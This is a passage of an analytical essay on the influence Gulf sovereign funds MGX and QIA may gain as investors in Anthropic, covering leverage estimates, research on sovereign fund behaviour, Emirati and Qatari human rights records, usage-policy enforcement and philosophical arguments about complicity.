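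There is no public sign that CFIUS has reviewed either fund's investment in Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that no review took place, because the law requires the committee to keep what companies submit confidential. The committee can also open a case after a deal has closed. If it had imposed conditions that seriously restricted Anthropic's business, the company would probably have had to disclose them in its prospectus, and press accounts of the filing mention none. A review that ended without conditions would not appear there.

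### Anthropic's ownership rule for customers

Anthropic set its own ownership rule for customers in September 2025, in the same week that it announced QIA's investment. It already refused to sell Claude in certain places, including China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are controlled by owners in those places, so a Chinese company could no longer get access by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. The banned companies include any that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in those places.

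Anthropic's ownership rule applies to customers, not shareholders, and it doesn't restrict the Gulf funds even as customers. Anthropic sells Claude in the UAE and Qatar, so a company wholly owned by Abu Dhabi can use it, but a Singapore company with a Chinese majority owner can't. Anthropic gave authoritarian control as the reason for the rule, but the rule is based on a list of permitted countries, which includes these two authoritarian states that are friendly to the United States.

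The rule's treatment of minority owners supports Amodei's position, because it uses the same idea as the memo, that an owner is dangerous when it can tell the company what to do. A start-up with a 20 per cent Chinese shareholder can remain a customer as long as that shareholder doesn't control it in some other way. It would be odd for Anthropic to accept that start-up but treat a shareholder with 2 per cent of Anthropic's own stock as a threat. The percentage test is generous, though, since on its own it would allow a Chinese state fund to own 49 per cent of a company that builds on Claude. CFIUS would be interested in a much smaller stake if it came with an observer seat, and Anthropic's broader wording about control allows the company to refuse such a customer too.

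Anthropic justified the rule by arguing that companies controlled by authoritarian states can face legal demands to share data or help intelligence services, and that their managers can't easily refuse. That applies as much to MGX and QIA as to a Chinese company, which is awkward for Anthropic's own fundraising. Although neither fund can compel Anthropic to do anything, their governments can compel them to share what they know. Anthropic should therefore assume that anything it tells either fund in confidence is available to the state that owns that fund, so the undisclosed information rights are a bigger concern than the votes.

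## How an investor without control can still have influence

Amodei acknowledged that investors without special rights could still have influence. In the memo, as The American Bazaar quotes it, he wrote that "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give Gulf funds "some soft power" and make it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future". The published excerpts do not define "these things", but they probably include data centres in the Gulf, which he ruled out in the same message. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to them, "and then hold firm if they ask."

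This remedy applies when an investor makes a request and the company refuses. How easily the company can refuse depends on what it would lose if the investor left. A company may also try to please an investor who hasn't asked for anything, and then there is no request to refuse.

### The cost of replacing an investor

A simple measure of an investor's leverage is what it would cost the company to do without that investor. Let *V* be the pre-money valuation, which is the value that investors put on the company before adding their own money, and let *R* be the amount they add. The new investors receive *R* ÷ (*V* + *R*) of the company. If one backer leaves and others fill the gap only at a lower valuation *V*′, existing holders have to give up a larger share. At the original valuation, that extra share is worth

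*R* × (*V* − *V*′) ÷ (*V*′ + *R*).

In the Series G, *V* was $350 billion and *R* was $30 billion. The table includes hypothetical cases in which losing one backer would have cut the valuation by 2 per cent, or by 40 per cent if capital had been scarce. In the last row, also hypothetical, Anthropic, now listed, sells another $1 billion of stock at 5 per cent below its first closing price because a fund declined to buy.

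| Situation | Amount raised | Pre-money valuation | New investors' share | Cost to existing holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series G, many willing investors | $30 billion | $343 billion instead of $350 billion | 8.0% instead of 7.9% | $0.6 billion |
| The same round, capital scarce | $30 billion | $210 billion instead of $350 billion | 12.5% instead of 7.9% | $17.5 billion |
| After the IPO | $1 billion | $1,672 billion instead of $1,760 billion | 0.06% in both cases | $0.05 billion |

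The same fund investing the same amount has about thirty times as much leverage in the second row as in the first. If nobody would replace the fund's money at any price, the company would have to cancel orders for chips, and even the second row would understate the cost. Amodei had some reason to fear a shortage of capital in July 2025, but by the time of the Series G, Anthropic's position was much closer to the first row.

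Other investors put in at least as much as MGX is likely to have paid. Iconiq had invested more than $6 billion by autumn 2026, and Sequoia $3 billion that year alone, according to The Business Times. Google and Amazon would be much harder to replace. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* reports that Google had committed up to $40 billion and that Amazon had agreed in April to add up to $20 billion. Both also supply Anthropic with computing, which no Gulf fund does.

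The IPO reduced the funds' leverage further. Anthropic had $131.85 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to SmartAsset. The offering then raised about $81.3 billion, nearly all of which went to the company. With that much money, the company could lose every Gulf investor and not need to replace them for some time.

But Anthropic's leverage over its investors could shrink again. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that the company must make many of its computing payments even if it doesn't use the capacity, and that it warned of slower growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has contracted for. If revenue disappointed and share prices fell across the industry, the company might have to raise money when few investors wanted to provide it.

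Sovereign funds often invest in times of financial trouble. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) found that 49 per cent of the sovereign fund investments in its sample took place during a banking or financial crisis, against 4 per cent of purchases by private financial firms. The gap is partly due to the data, because Norway's fund made about 40 per cent of the sovereign purchases and its American holdings could be tracked quarterly only from late 2006, just before the financial crisis. *Friends or Foes?* (Kotter and Lel, 2011) also found that sovereign funds prefer large companies in financial difficulty. Gulf funds may therefore have the most leverage over Anthropic when it is least able to resist pressure.

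### The next round and the threat to sell

An investor can gain influence by hinting at future money without committing to it. A fund that has put in $1 billion and talks about $5 billion gives the company a reason to keep it happy until the money arrives. MGX can plausibly talk about large sums, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that it wants to manage more than $100 billion. Executives may yield because they have already planned their spending around the next funding round, and the people who talk to the fund are usually the ones who most want the deal.

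Evidence of such influence would be a concession by Anthropic shortly before a funding round closed, or a fund that dropped out after Anthropic refused one. MGX bought shares in February, May and November 2026 even though Amodei had ruled out Gulf data centres, so that refusal, at least, did not drive it away.

Now that Anthropic is listed, possible funding for data centres may matter more than a possible funding round. MGX and its partners own Aligned Data Centers and have committed another $5 billion to expanding it, according to Gulf News. They also plan to build up to three gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the AI developer Mistral, which will get priority access. An investor that can decide which developer gets scarce computing first has something to offer even a company with plenty of cash.

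Singapore's GIC shows how a purchase of shares can grow into this kind of relationship. According to Chong, GIC's technology head said the partnership with Anthropic had "grown well beyond the cheque". GIC has supported Anthropic's infrastructure, introduced its managers to business leaders and helped it expand abroad. An investor that helps in so many ways is harder to replace than one that only holds shares, though none of this suggests that GIC has asked for anything improper.

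A fund can also threaten to sell its shares. A large sale may push down the share price, which reduces the value of employees' stock and the amount the company raises from each new share. *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments* (Dewenter, Han and Malatesta, 2010) found that share prices fell when sovereign funds announced sales, though it covered only 45 sales.

Carrying out this threat would be expensive for MGX. If its selling pushed the price down by 5 per cent, a stake of $25 billion would lose up to $1.25 billion. Bortolotti and colleagues add that sovereign funds are reluctant to sell large blocks because doing so can anger managers and regulators in the host country. MGX also has an image as a long-term investor to protect. A regulatory filing might eventually show that MGX had sold, but not whether it had first threatened to.

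### Customers in the Gulf and friends in Washington

The investing states can also buy Claude, or stop buying it. Abu Dhabi is spending $3.5 billion to become what it calls the first AI-native government by the end of 2027, according to The National. An official who wanted a favour from Anthropic could hint that a share of that spending depended on it.

The sums are modest for Anthropic. It had $33.24 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of about $44 billion. If Abu Dhabi spent its entire $3.5 billion on Claude in one year, that would be 8 per cent of revenue, and most of the money will surely go to other suppliers. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, so it would hardly notice losing a few Emirati ministries.

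These totals would understate the pressure inside the company, because sales staff care about their own region's contracts. A ministry might ask Anthropic to process its data inside the UAE, which would reopen the question of Gulf data centres. Or a state company might break the rules on surveillance, and Anthropic would have to decide whether to suspend a customer that shares an owner with one of its largest financial investors. If Anthropic were unusually slow to suspend that customer, or made an exception that other customers did not get, that would be good evidence of influence.

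Gulf investors may have more to offer in Washington. The prospectus warns that Anthropic's public positions could bring "political backlash", and CNA reports that the Defense Department has barred the company as a supplier and labelled it a national security risk. The Gulf funds are much more welcome in Washington. The National reports that MGX owns part of the joint venture that kept TikTok operating in the United States, and Semafor reports that QIA plans to invest $500 billion in the country over a decade. An Emirati or Qatari official could speak in Anthropic's favor to U.S. officials, or decline to.

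Anthropic and the UAE want opposite things from Washington on chips, though. If an Emirati official were asked to help, the obvious favour to request in return would be that Anthropic say less about export controls. American lobbying registers would show paid contacts on the company's behalf, but not a private conversation between a Gulf ruler and the president.

Some evidence suggests that sovereign investment changes how American companies behave in politics. *Sovereign wealth fund investments and the US political process* (Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell, 2017) examines companies' campaign contributions before and after a sovereign fund bought shares. It finds that the funds favoured politically active companies, whose contributions then rose. A Smith School of Business summary of the study puts the rise at almost threefold relative to a control group. This doesn't show that any fund asked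 for the increase, and companies that already planned to spend more on politics might have been more attractive to foreign states.

### Silence before anyone asks

A company can give way to an investor without hearing a word from it. Suppose an executive thinks that offending the fund would make it leave with probability *q*, and that replacing it would cost *C*. On financial grounds alone, the company should make any concession that costs less than

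*q* × *C*.

If the chance of departure is 10 per cent and the cost is $0.56 billion, as in the first row of the table, the limit is $56 million. Giving a foreign government access to model weights would cost Anthropic far more than that in lost customers, staff and security. Cutting a paragraph about Emirati surveillance from a policy paper would cost almost nothing. Low leverage therefore protects Anthropic well against demands for technology but does little to prevent self-censorship.

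The calculation ignores principle, and Anthropic's staff may care a great deal about being free to criticise governments. But people who leave out a critical paragraph rarely feel they are breaching a principle, because they can usually find another reason to cut it, such as length or the view that China is the bigger problem.

This also makes self-censorship very hard to detect. One could compare how a company discusses governments that own its shares with how it discusses similar governments that do not, before and after the investment. At Anthropic this would reveal little, because the company hardly criticised the Gulf states by name even before it took their money. An early draft with a paragraph that someone later removed would be better evidence, but companies do not publish such drafts.

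In a rough parallel from the United States, Tu, Wen and colleagues found in a working paper, *The Invisible Handshake*, that listed companies donate significantly more to politicians from a state when that state's public pension funds own more of their shares. The researchers suspect an exchange of favours, in which case someone may well have asked for the donations. But the pattern would look the same if managers had guessed what would please an important shareholder.

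"Hold firm if they ask" is therefore a reasonable rule for data centres, board seats and access to research, where a fund has to make a request and Anthropic can keep a record of its answer. The rule would be more reliable if the company had published it. Amodei made his promise in a private message, and outsiders can hold him to it only because someone leaked the message. The rule doesn't stop Anthropic from keeping quiet about its investors' governments without being asked. A company worried about that would need to let people with no part in fundraising decide what it says about those governments.

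### How sovereign funds behave as owners

Researchers have studied sovereign funds' investments in listed companies for almost twenty years. They disagree about whether the funds are passive, partly because they measure different things.

Bortolotti and colleagues compared 1,018 investments that sovereign funds made between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 share purchases by private financial firms. They measured each company's abnormal return, the change in its share price beyond what the wider market's movement would predict. Over the three days around the announcement, the abnormal return averaged 0.84 per cent for sovereign fund investments and 4.82 per cent for private purchases. Much of the gap arises because sovereign funds tend to buy smaller stakes in larger companies. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, a "sovereign wealth fund discount" of 1.31 percentage points remained.

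The discount could mean that investors expect sovereign funds to meddle for political reasons, or that they expect them to do nothing about bad managers. The discount was larger when funds under close government control bought bigger stakes, and when a fund took a seat on the board, which suggests that investors fear meddling. In the three years after sovereign funds invested, the companies' profitability and sales growth also worsened compared with companies that private investors had bought into.

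Sovereign funds rarely took board seats when they invested abroad. They appointed directors in 6.7 per cent of those deals, against 29.5 per cent for comparable private investors and 30 per cent in the funds' own domestic deals. QIA had directors at about a tenth of the companies it bought into. Mubadala, a founder of MGX, had none in 16 deals, although its average stake was 34 per cent.

In *Taming Leviathan*, Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss (2017) returned to the same data and separated funds by political system. The discount was 1.57 points for autocratic funds and 1.11 points for democratic ones. Autocratic funds did better when they signalled that they would stay passive, yet they were more likely than democratic funds to invest directly and in regulated industries. The researchers concluded that autocratic funds value influence enough to pay for it. The finding is suggestive, but these funds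 also invested more at home, where a government has many other ways to influence a company.

Kotter and Lel reached a milder conclusion. An early version of their study, *Friends or Foes?* (2008), examined 163 announcements and found that share prices rose by an average of 2.1 per cent over two days. Profitability, growth and governance did not change significantly over the following three years. In the published version, which covered 417 investments, they again found no substantial long-run effect and likened sovereign funds to passive institutional investors. Part of the apparent conflict with the discount comes from the choice of comparison group. Kotter and Lel compared the companies with similar ones that no sovereign fund had invested in, whereas Bortolotti and colleagues compared them with companies that had attracted a private investor. If private investors improve companies and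 sovereign funds have no effect, only the second comparison would show a discount.

Dewenter and colleagues disagree more directly. They studied 227 purchases and found that sovereign funds were active investors in slightly more than half of the companies. Fernandes also reports that companies were better monitored and raised more capital after large purchases. By contrast, Rose's *Sovereign Investing and Corporate Governance* describes sovereign funds, except Norway's, as almost entirely disengaged from the governance of American companies. These accounts are partly compatible, because a fund can help a company win contracts or enter new markets without taking part in its shareholder votes.

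On balance, the research gives Amodei some support. Foreign sovereign funds seldom seek formal power, and there is little sign that small stakes ruin companies. The median sovereign purchase in the 2015 study was 1.23 per cent of a company, close to MGX's estimated holding in Anthropic.

In other respects the companies studied are a poor match for an AI laboratory. Technology companies received only 6 per cent of the investments, and the data end before any of today's leading laboratories sold a product. Only 13 per cent of the deals put new money into the company. In the rest, the fund bought existing shares, so the managers had not received its money and had less reason to hope for more. Anthropic, by contrast, sold new shares to the Gulf funds in round after round, the situation in which Amodei expected soft power to arise.

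The studies also measure share prices and profits. A company that stopped criticising the UAE, or gave Abu Dhabi early access to a new model, would probably look normal on both, or possibly better.

### General Electric and OpenAI

The 2015 study gives more detail about General Electric, the American industrial and technology group. In 2009, Mubadala announced that it owned about 0.6 per cent of the company and intended to become one of its ten largest shareholders. The following year, the two launched Mubadala GE Capital, a finance company in Abu Dhabi to which they committed equal capital. It was intended partly to develop the emirate's financial sector and train its citizens. The credit rating agency Moody's later called the venture a "weak intrinsic franchise" with "modest profitability".

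Bortolotti and colleagues read this as a favour in return for investment, which put Abu Dhabi's development ahead of the interests of General Electric's shareholders. Their evidence is circumstantial, since companies often start disappointing joint ventures without pressure from shareholders. If they are right, the case is very relevant to Anthropic, because the stake in General Electric was smaller than MGX's stake in Anthropic and was announced with the prospect of further buying.

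OpenAI is a closer comparison. MGX owns shares in OpenAI and is a partner in Stargate, and the cluster G42 is building in Abu Dhabi will be OpenAI's first large data centre campus outside the United States. Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*, which has a promotional tone, reports that OpenAI signed four more agreements with Abu Dhabi government bodies and companies on 2 November 2026, with the emirate's crown prince present.

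Commercial interest is enough to explain both the campus and the $15.2 billion investment that Microsoft has announced in the UAE. OpenAI wants computing power and customers wherever it can get them, and Microsoft doesn't depend on Gulf capital. OpenAI's case shows that a company can have both Gulf shareholders and Gulf data centres, but it provides little evidence about whether either led to the other.

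Cases like these make it seem that investors seek favours more often than they do, because few people write about a fund that bought shares in a company and then asked for nothing. Mubadala's 16 investments without a single board appointment help correct that impression, though they rule out only the most visible kind of influence.

### One shareholder in three laboratories

Besides Anthropic, MGX has backed OpenAI and xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX. Semafor notes that QIA has invested in both Anthropic and xAI. These holdings increase the funds' soft power in some ways and reduce it in others.

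MGX can easily put its next billion dollars into a competitor, so it needs Anthropic less than it would if Anthropic were the only frontier developer selling shares. MGX can also compare how each company treats Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI signs agreements there and Anthropic refuses to build there, Anthropic's executives can notice the difference without any complaint from MGX.

On the other hand, MGX profits if any of the three succeeds. It has no reason to damage Anthropic to help OpenAI, and an estimated $20 billion of its gains depends on Anthropic's share price. Its stakes in Anthropic's rivals also give Anthropic a strong commercial reason to tell MGX very little. MGX's directors discussed revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI together at an October 2026 meeting, according to Gulf News, so anything confidential that one company tells MGX could reach people who also follow the other.

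MGX owns stakes in both Anthropic and SpaceX, and Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion to lease computing capacity. If Anthropic pays a high price, MGX recovers some of its loss through SpaceX. Its stakes are too small for it to set the terms, but it has less reason to want a low price than an investor that owns only Anthropic.

The effect on public debate may matter more than any of these commercial conflicts. Each laboratory could replace MGX at modest cost, but each has the same small reason not to offend it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI separately decide that criticising the UAE isn't worth the trouble, it will face much less criticism from the people who know most about what AI can do for a surveillance state.

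## What the investing states gain

The limits on the Gulf funds' votes and rights do not restrict what the funds' owners can gain from Anthropic. A shareholder without control still makes money when the share price rises. It can also buy the company's products and advertise its connection with the company.

### The profit

MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on its stake after Anthropic's first day of trading. By 24 November the shares had fallen to $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). If MGX holds 227 to 279 million shares, as estimated earlier, the fall cut its gain to about $16 billion.

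Abu Dhabi is so rich that a gain of $16 billion or $20 billion does not change its finances much. Khaleej Times' *بـ10.7 تريليون درهم..الإمارات رابع أكبر مستثمر سيادي عالمياً*, citing estimates by the research firm Global SWF, puts the assets of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) at $1.18 trillion, Mubadala at $358 billion and the state holding company ADQ at $251 billion. The lower figure is 0.9 per cent of their combined $1.79 trillion, and the higher is 1.1 per cent.

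The state may not keep all of the gain, because some of the money in MGX's first fund belongs to outside investors. MGX has not said whether that fund holds the Anthropic shares. The gain may also become cash soon. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the board discussed selling some holdings to give investors early payouts.

If MGX had never bought Anthropic shares, it would have invested the money elsewhere. What Anthropic did for Abu Dhabi is therefore the excess over what the same money would have earned in other investments. If *r* is the yearly return on those investments and *t* is the number of years since each purchase, then

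excess = gain − the sum, over all purchases, of cost × ((1 + *r*)^*t* − 1).

The table applies this to the two cases estimated earlier. In both, MGX's holding includes the block that Mubadala's subsidiary agreed to buy from FTX in 2024 for $0.5 billion. The remaining shares cost $1.6 billion if MGX bought them in the Series G, or $6.6 billion if it bought them in the Series H.

| Yearly return elsewhere | Excess, total cost $2.1 billion | Excess, total cost $7.1 billion |
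|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (ADIA over 20 years) | $19.8 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 10.7% (Mubadala over 5 years) | $19.7 billion | $19.5 billion |
| 50% (hypothetical) | $18.5 billion | $17.6 billion |

The first return comes from Al-Ittihad's *6.6% معدل العائد السنوي في «جهاز أبوظبي للاستثمار» على مدى 20 عاماً* (2026) and the second from Mubadala's own results for 2025. The choice between them hardly matters because MGX spent little and held most of its later shares for only a few months. Even if the alternative investment had grown 50% a year, almost all of MGX's gain would exceed what it would have earned there.

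But $15.7 billion of that $20 billion excess came from the FTX block, which Anthropic did not sell and received no money for. The shares Anthropic issued to MGX in 2026 earned about $4 billion more than Mubadala's usual return by the first close, and between $2.3 billion and $3.3 billion more by 24 November. These figures are the best estimate of what Abu Dhabi gained from the decision Amodei defended in the memo.

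The estimate assumes that MGX owned the FTX block, which no document proves. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026) gives this some support by calling the Series G purchase a "follow-on investment", which implies that MGX already owned shares. VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* also names Lightspeed, with just over 2 per cent, as Anthropic's largest financial investor, so MGX is unlikely to hold a much larger stake bought at 2026 prices. If MGX did buy all its shares in the Series G, nearly all of the $20 billion came from Anthropic's own sale.

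Qatar's whole gain comes from shares that Anthropic issued, unless QIA also bought from other holders. Each $1 billion that QIA put into the Series F had earned $4.8 billion by 24 November. An investment of about $700 million in that round would therefore have earned Qatar as much as Abu Dhabi earned on the shares it bought from Anthropic. QIA has not disclosed how much it invested, but Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* puts QIA's total spending on AI and digital technology in 2025 at $4 billion. Even $1 billion in the Series F would have earned less than 1 per cent of the assets that QIA managed at the time, which Maceda's *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise* gives as $557 billion.

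### Why the money is hard to trace

Money is fungible. Profit from Anthropic joins oil revenue and the returns on hundreds of other investments, and the government can pay for hospitals, weapons and surveillance out of the total. If a government with $1.79 trillion in its funds sells some Anthropic shares in the same month that it buys spyware, the sale did not make the purchase possible, because the government could have afforded the spyware anyway.

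An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose Abu Dhabi spends 4 per cent of any new wealth each year, and 5 per cent of that spending goes to internal security. A gain of $16 billion would then add

$16 billion × 0.04 × 0.05 = $32 million

a year to the security budget. That would buy a lot of surveillance software, but outsiders could not identify it in the accounts, and the rulers could have spent the same amount without Anthropic. The lack of a traceable link therefore doesn't show that the money has no effect. It shows that the effect is probably small and that nobody can connect it to a particular victim.

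### Sheikh Tahnoon and the Emirati record

Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX and G42 and serves as national security adviser. In June 2026 he also led a council that reviewed the results of Abu Dhabi's biggest sovereign funds, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026). AI Now Institute's *Beyond Techwashing* (2024), an essay from an American research group critical of the AI industry, describes G42 as an arm of the state. For example, a G42 company works with the Interior Ministry on civil defence. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both surveillance and MGX's investment staff, though none of this shows that the staff take part in surveillance.

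The best-known allegation concerns ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government reportedly used for surveillance. The *New York Times* reported this in 2019, based on its own investigation and on American officials who knew of a classified assessment. ToTok was attractive because its calls worked in the UAE, which blocked calls on WhatsApp and Skype. Users gave the app access to their contacts, microphone and location, so it needed no hidden malware. Apple and Google removed it from their stores.

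Bill Marczak's 2020 analysis traced the ToTok app to G42. According to The Intercept, it also placed Sheikh Tahnoon at the centre of many other hacking and espionage operations. The claim that AI searched every chat is less well supported because it comes from one anonymous engineer. One of ToTok's creators defended the app to the Associated Press, and the Emirati telecoms regulator said the country's laws forbid unlawful interception.

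Surveillance can lead to prison, as the case of the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor shows. In 2016, Marczak and a colleague found that someone had tried to infect Mansoor's iPhone with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO, and concluded that the UAE was the likely operator. Police arrested Mansoor the following year, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for what he had written online. In 2021 the UAE's foreign ministry called broader allegations that the country had used Pegasus against journalists "categorically false".

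Besides the disappearances and pursuit of critics abroad quoted earlier, the State Department's report for 2024 lists censorship and limits on trade unions. In July 2024, an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life in prison in a mass trial of government critics. State media said the defendants had run a terrorist organisation, while human rights groups said many had already served long sentences for much the same conduct.

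Newspapers work under similar pressure. In 2022 the daily *Al Roeya* dismissed most of its staff after reporting on public anger over fuel prices, according to AI Now Institute. It belonged to a media group owned by Sheikh Mansour, who now chairs Mubadala. The group said it had already planned to replace the paper with a business news service. The group also publishes *The National*, which has covered MGX's profit on Anthropic warmly.

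### Qatar's record

Qatar's record is bad in a different way, and critics of Anthropic's Gulf investors have paid it less attention. Freedom House's 2025 edition gave Qatar 25 points out of 100, against 18 for the UAE and 9 for China. In recent years, State Department reports on Qatar have listed restrictions on speech, a ban on political parties and limits on independent unions. The Trump administration shortened the 2024 reports for every country by dropping whole subjects, so a shorter list is not evidence of improvement.

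Qatar's most serious abuses involve the migrant workers who make up most of its population. Under the sponsorship system, workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country, so they could not easily get away from an employer who withheld wages. Qatar removed most of these requirements by 2020 and set a minimum wage for all workers in 2021. The government cites these reforms, while human rights groups report that unpaid wages and retaliation against workers who complain remain common.

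Workers who describe these conditions publicly also take a risk. In 2021 the authorities held Malcolm Bidali, a Kenyan security guard who blogged about migrants' lives, for about a month. They accused him of taking money from a foreign agent to spread disinformation, and a court later fined him.

No published evidence links QIA or its chairman to a surveillance operation like ToTok. QIA's profit from Anthropic also strengthens an authoritarian government, but the country's security chief doesn't run the fund. The objection to Gulf money over AI surveillance is therefore much stronger against MGX than against QIA.

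### Claude as a tool for Gulf governments

Anthropic's usage policy is meant to stop governments from using Claude for this kind of repression. The version that took effect in September 2025 forbids customers from using Claude to track people's location or communications without consent, to do predictive policing, or to identify content for a government to censor. Anthropic can agree to different terms with selected government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The known exceptions are for American agencies, and nobody has reported one for a Gulf state.

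Anthropic enforces the policy by running automated classifiers over requests, having staff investigate suspicious accounts, and suspending customers who break the rules. In April 2025 it announced that it had banned an operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for paying clients. Some of the accounts promoted the UAE as a place to do business. Anthropic did not identify the clients, so the announcement doesn't show that the Emirati government paid for the campaign. But the finding might embarrass Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic published it three months before Amodei told staff about the Gulf money.

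Surveillance is harder to catch than a network of fake accounts. "Translate these messages and list anyone who is angry about fuel prices" could come from a market researcher or a secret police force. A careful operator could also split the job so that Claude only translates and another program picks out names. Anthropic sees even less when a customer reaches Claude through a cloud company. Amazon, for example, says model makers can't see what customers enter in its Bedrock service, so Anthropic depends on Amazon's checks.

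The UAE would keep this capability even if Anthropic enforced its usage policy perfectly. G42 released an Arabic language model called Jais for anyone to download, and an Abu Dhabi institute released another called Falcon. A security agency can run such models on its own machines, where no foreign company can cut it off, and they may be good enough for reading Arabic chat messages. The usage policy therefore does more to keep Anthropic out of Emirati surveillance than to prevent the surveillance. Claude has a larger advantage in harder work such as writing software, including software for hacking.

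The Intercept's finding that G42 and MGX set up access to Claude fits a routine procedure. When a company wants its staff to sign in with their work accounts, the provider issues a unique code, an administrator adds it to the public DNS records for the company's domain, and the provider checks that it is there. Only someone who controls the domain can change its records. The Intercept doesn't name the type of record it found, but codes of this kind would match its description.

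Such a record is good evidence that someone at the company arranged access, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is still active, because old codes can stay in place for years. A missing record would prove little, since staff can use Claude through a cloud provider. MGX has an obvious legitimate use for Claude because it is building MaGiX, an in-house platform whose AI agents are supposed to help it choose better investments. WAM's report on the platform doesn't mention which models it runs on. G42's use matters more because of its history with ToTok, and Anthropic could easily say whether it checks that account more closely than others.

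### What the association is worth

Abu Dhabi can't easily buy a reputation as a responsible AI developer. MGX's publicity about Anthropic repeatedly mentions the company's work on safety and on interpretability, the study of how models produce their answers. The National reports that MGX's spokesperson called the IPO a validation of the firm's strategy. At an Abu Dhabi investment forum held in New York on the day of the listing, an official from the emirate's investment office said it was "privileged to have been associated with this story for a long time".

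This reputation may help the investing states with startup founders and American officials. A founder in California who hesitates to take money from a fund chaired by an intelligence chief may be reassured that Anthropic accepted it. Officials deciding whether to license chips for G42 may find it easier to approve them when a well-known, safety-minded company treats G42's home country as a normal shareholder. The AI Now Institute calls the wider practice "techwashing", the use of technology to make a repressive state look modern and open.

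Nobody has measured how much these benefits are worth, and Anthropic's contribution to them is easy to exaggerate. The UAE was getting American chips and partners before MGX co-led the Series G, and Anthropic has not praised the Emirati government. Publicity can also backfire, as when The Intercept told a new audience about ToTok because the UAE owned part of a company that campaigns against authoritarian AI. Still, the benefit is probably real, and MGX evidently thinks it worth advertising. Abu Dhabi may therefore be getting something from Anthropic that is harder to find elsewhere than a few billion dollars.

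### Stolen wealth and complicity

The philosopher Leif Wenar objects to the source of such wealth in *Blood Oil* (2016). He argues that nobody thinks an armed gang gains the right to sell petrol by seizing a petrol station. But when an armed group seizes a country, other states let their companies buy its oil, and their courts treat the buyers as the legal owners. Wenar calls this a survival of the rule that might makes right. He appeals instead to a principle in both main human rights treaties, that a country's resources belong to its people.

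On this view, a government may sell the oil only if the people could stop the sale. Citizens must be able to find out what their rulers sell and where the money goes, discuss it, and object without fear of prison. Wenar doesn't require full democracy, but the UAE fails even this weaker test. Its constitution makes each emirate's oil its public property, but its courts imprison people who question how the rulers govern. Many citizens may be happy with the arrangement because they receive generous benefits, but nobody can verify this while objecting is a crime.

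Anthropic accepts capital from Abu Dhabi that comes partly from oil, and returns a profit to the people who control it. On Wenar's argument, that profit, like the oil, belongs to the citizens, so Anthropic is paying it to people the citizens never authorised. This is a serious objection, but it applies more strongly to everyone who buys Gulf oil directly, which Anthropic does not do. Wenar's main remedy is for democracies to stop importing oil from such governments, and one AI company refusing Gulf investment would do little toward that.

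In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin ask how much blame falls on someone who contributes to another person's wrong. They separate complicity from merely associating with wrongdoers or tolerating what they do, because complicity requires some causal contribution. Its seriousness depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for their own act, and how much that act contributes. These factors roughly multiply, so a contribution of zero adds no blame, though sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds blame separately.

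Anthropic scores high on some of these factors. The wrongs include imprisoning peaceful critics, and Anthropic chose to raise the money knowing that, in Amodei's words, it would enrich "dictators". But it doesn't share the rulers' purpose, and its financial contribution to any particular abuse is close to zero. Giving G42 access to Claude could raise Anthropic's contribution sharply if G42 used it for surveillance, because Claude would then be a direct means of abuse. On this account, Anthropic's complicity depends more on how it supervises a few Gulf customers than on the billions it has added to their owners' wealth.

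### Replies in Anthropic's defence

An example Jonathan Glover gave in 1975 illustrates the danger of replying that Anthropic makes almost no difference. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, which makes no noticeable difference to any villager, but together they leave everyone hungry. Similarly, a hundred companies could each add 1 per cent to a dictator's wealth and each claim to be harmless.

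The analogy fails for money, because Abu Dhabi would have its oil even if every foreign company refused to sell it shares. It works better for reputation, which depends entirely on others' willingness to deal with Abu Dhabi. Each respected partner adds a little to that reputation, and oil wealth could not replace it if all of them refused.

Another reply is that ordinary people in the region benefit. Mubadala says its local investments added 45 billion dirhams, or about $12 billion, to Abu Dhabi's economy in 2025 and supported 98,000 jobs (Khan, 2026, *Mubadala's asset base grows 17% to $385bn on UAE portfolio boost*). These are the company's own figures, and some of those workers would have found other jobs without it. The fund also describes its purpose as earning returns for the government of Abu Dhabi, which then decides who benefits. Fungibility limits this reply too, since defenders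 can't trace Anthropic's profits to a clinic any more than critics can trace them to spyware. An extra dollar is probably spent much like the rest of the state's money, which goes to a great deal of ordinary public spending and some repression. On Wenar's view, even a generous share of the proceeds doesn't replace the citizens' right to decide.

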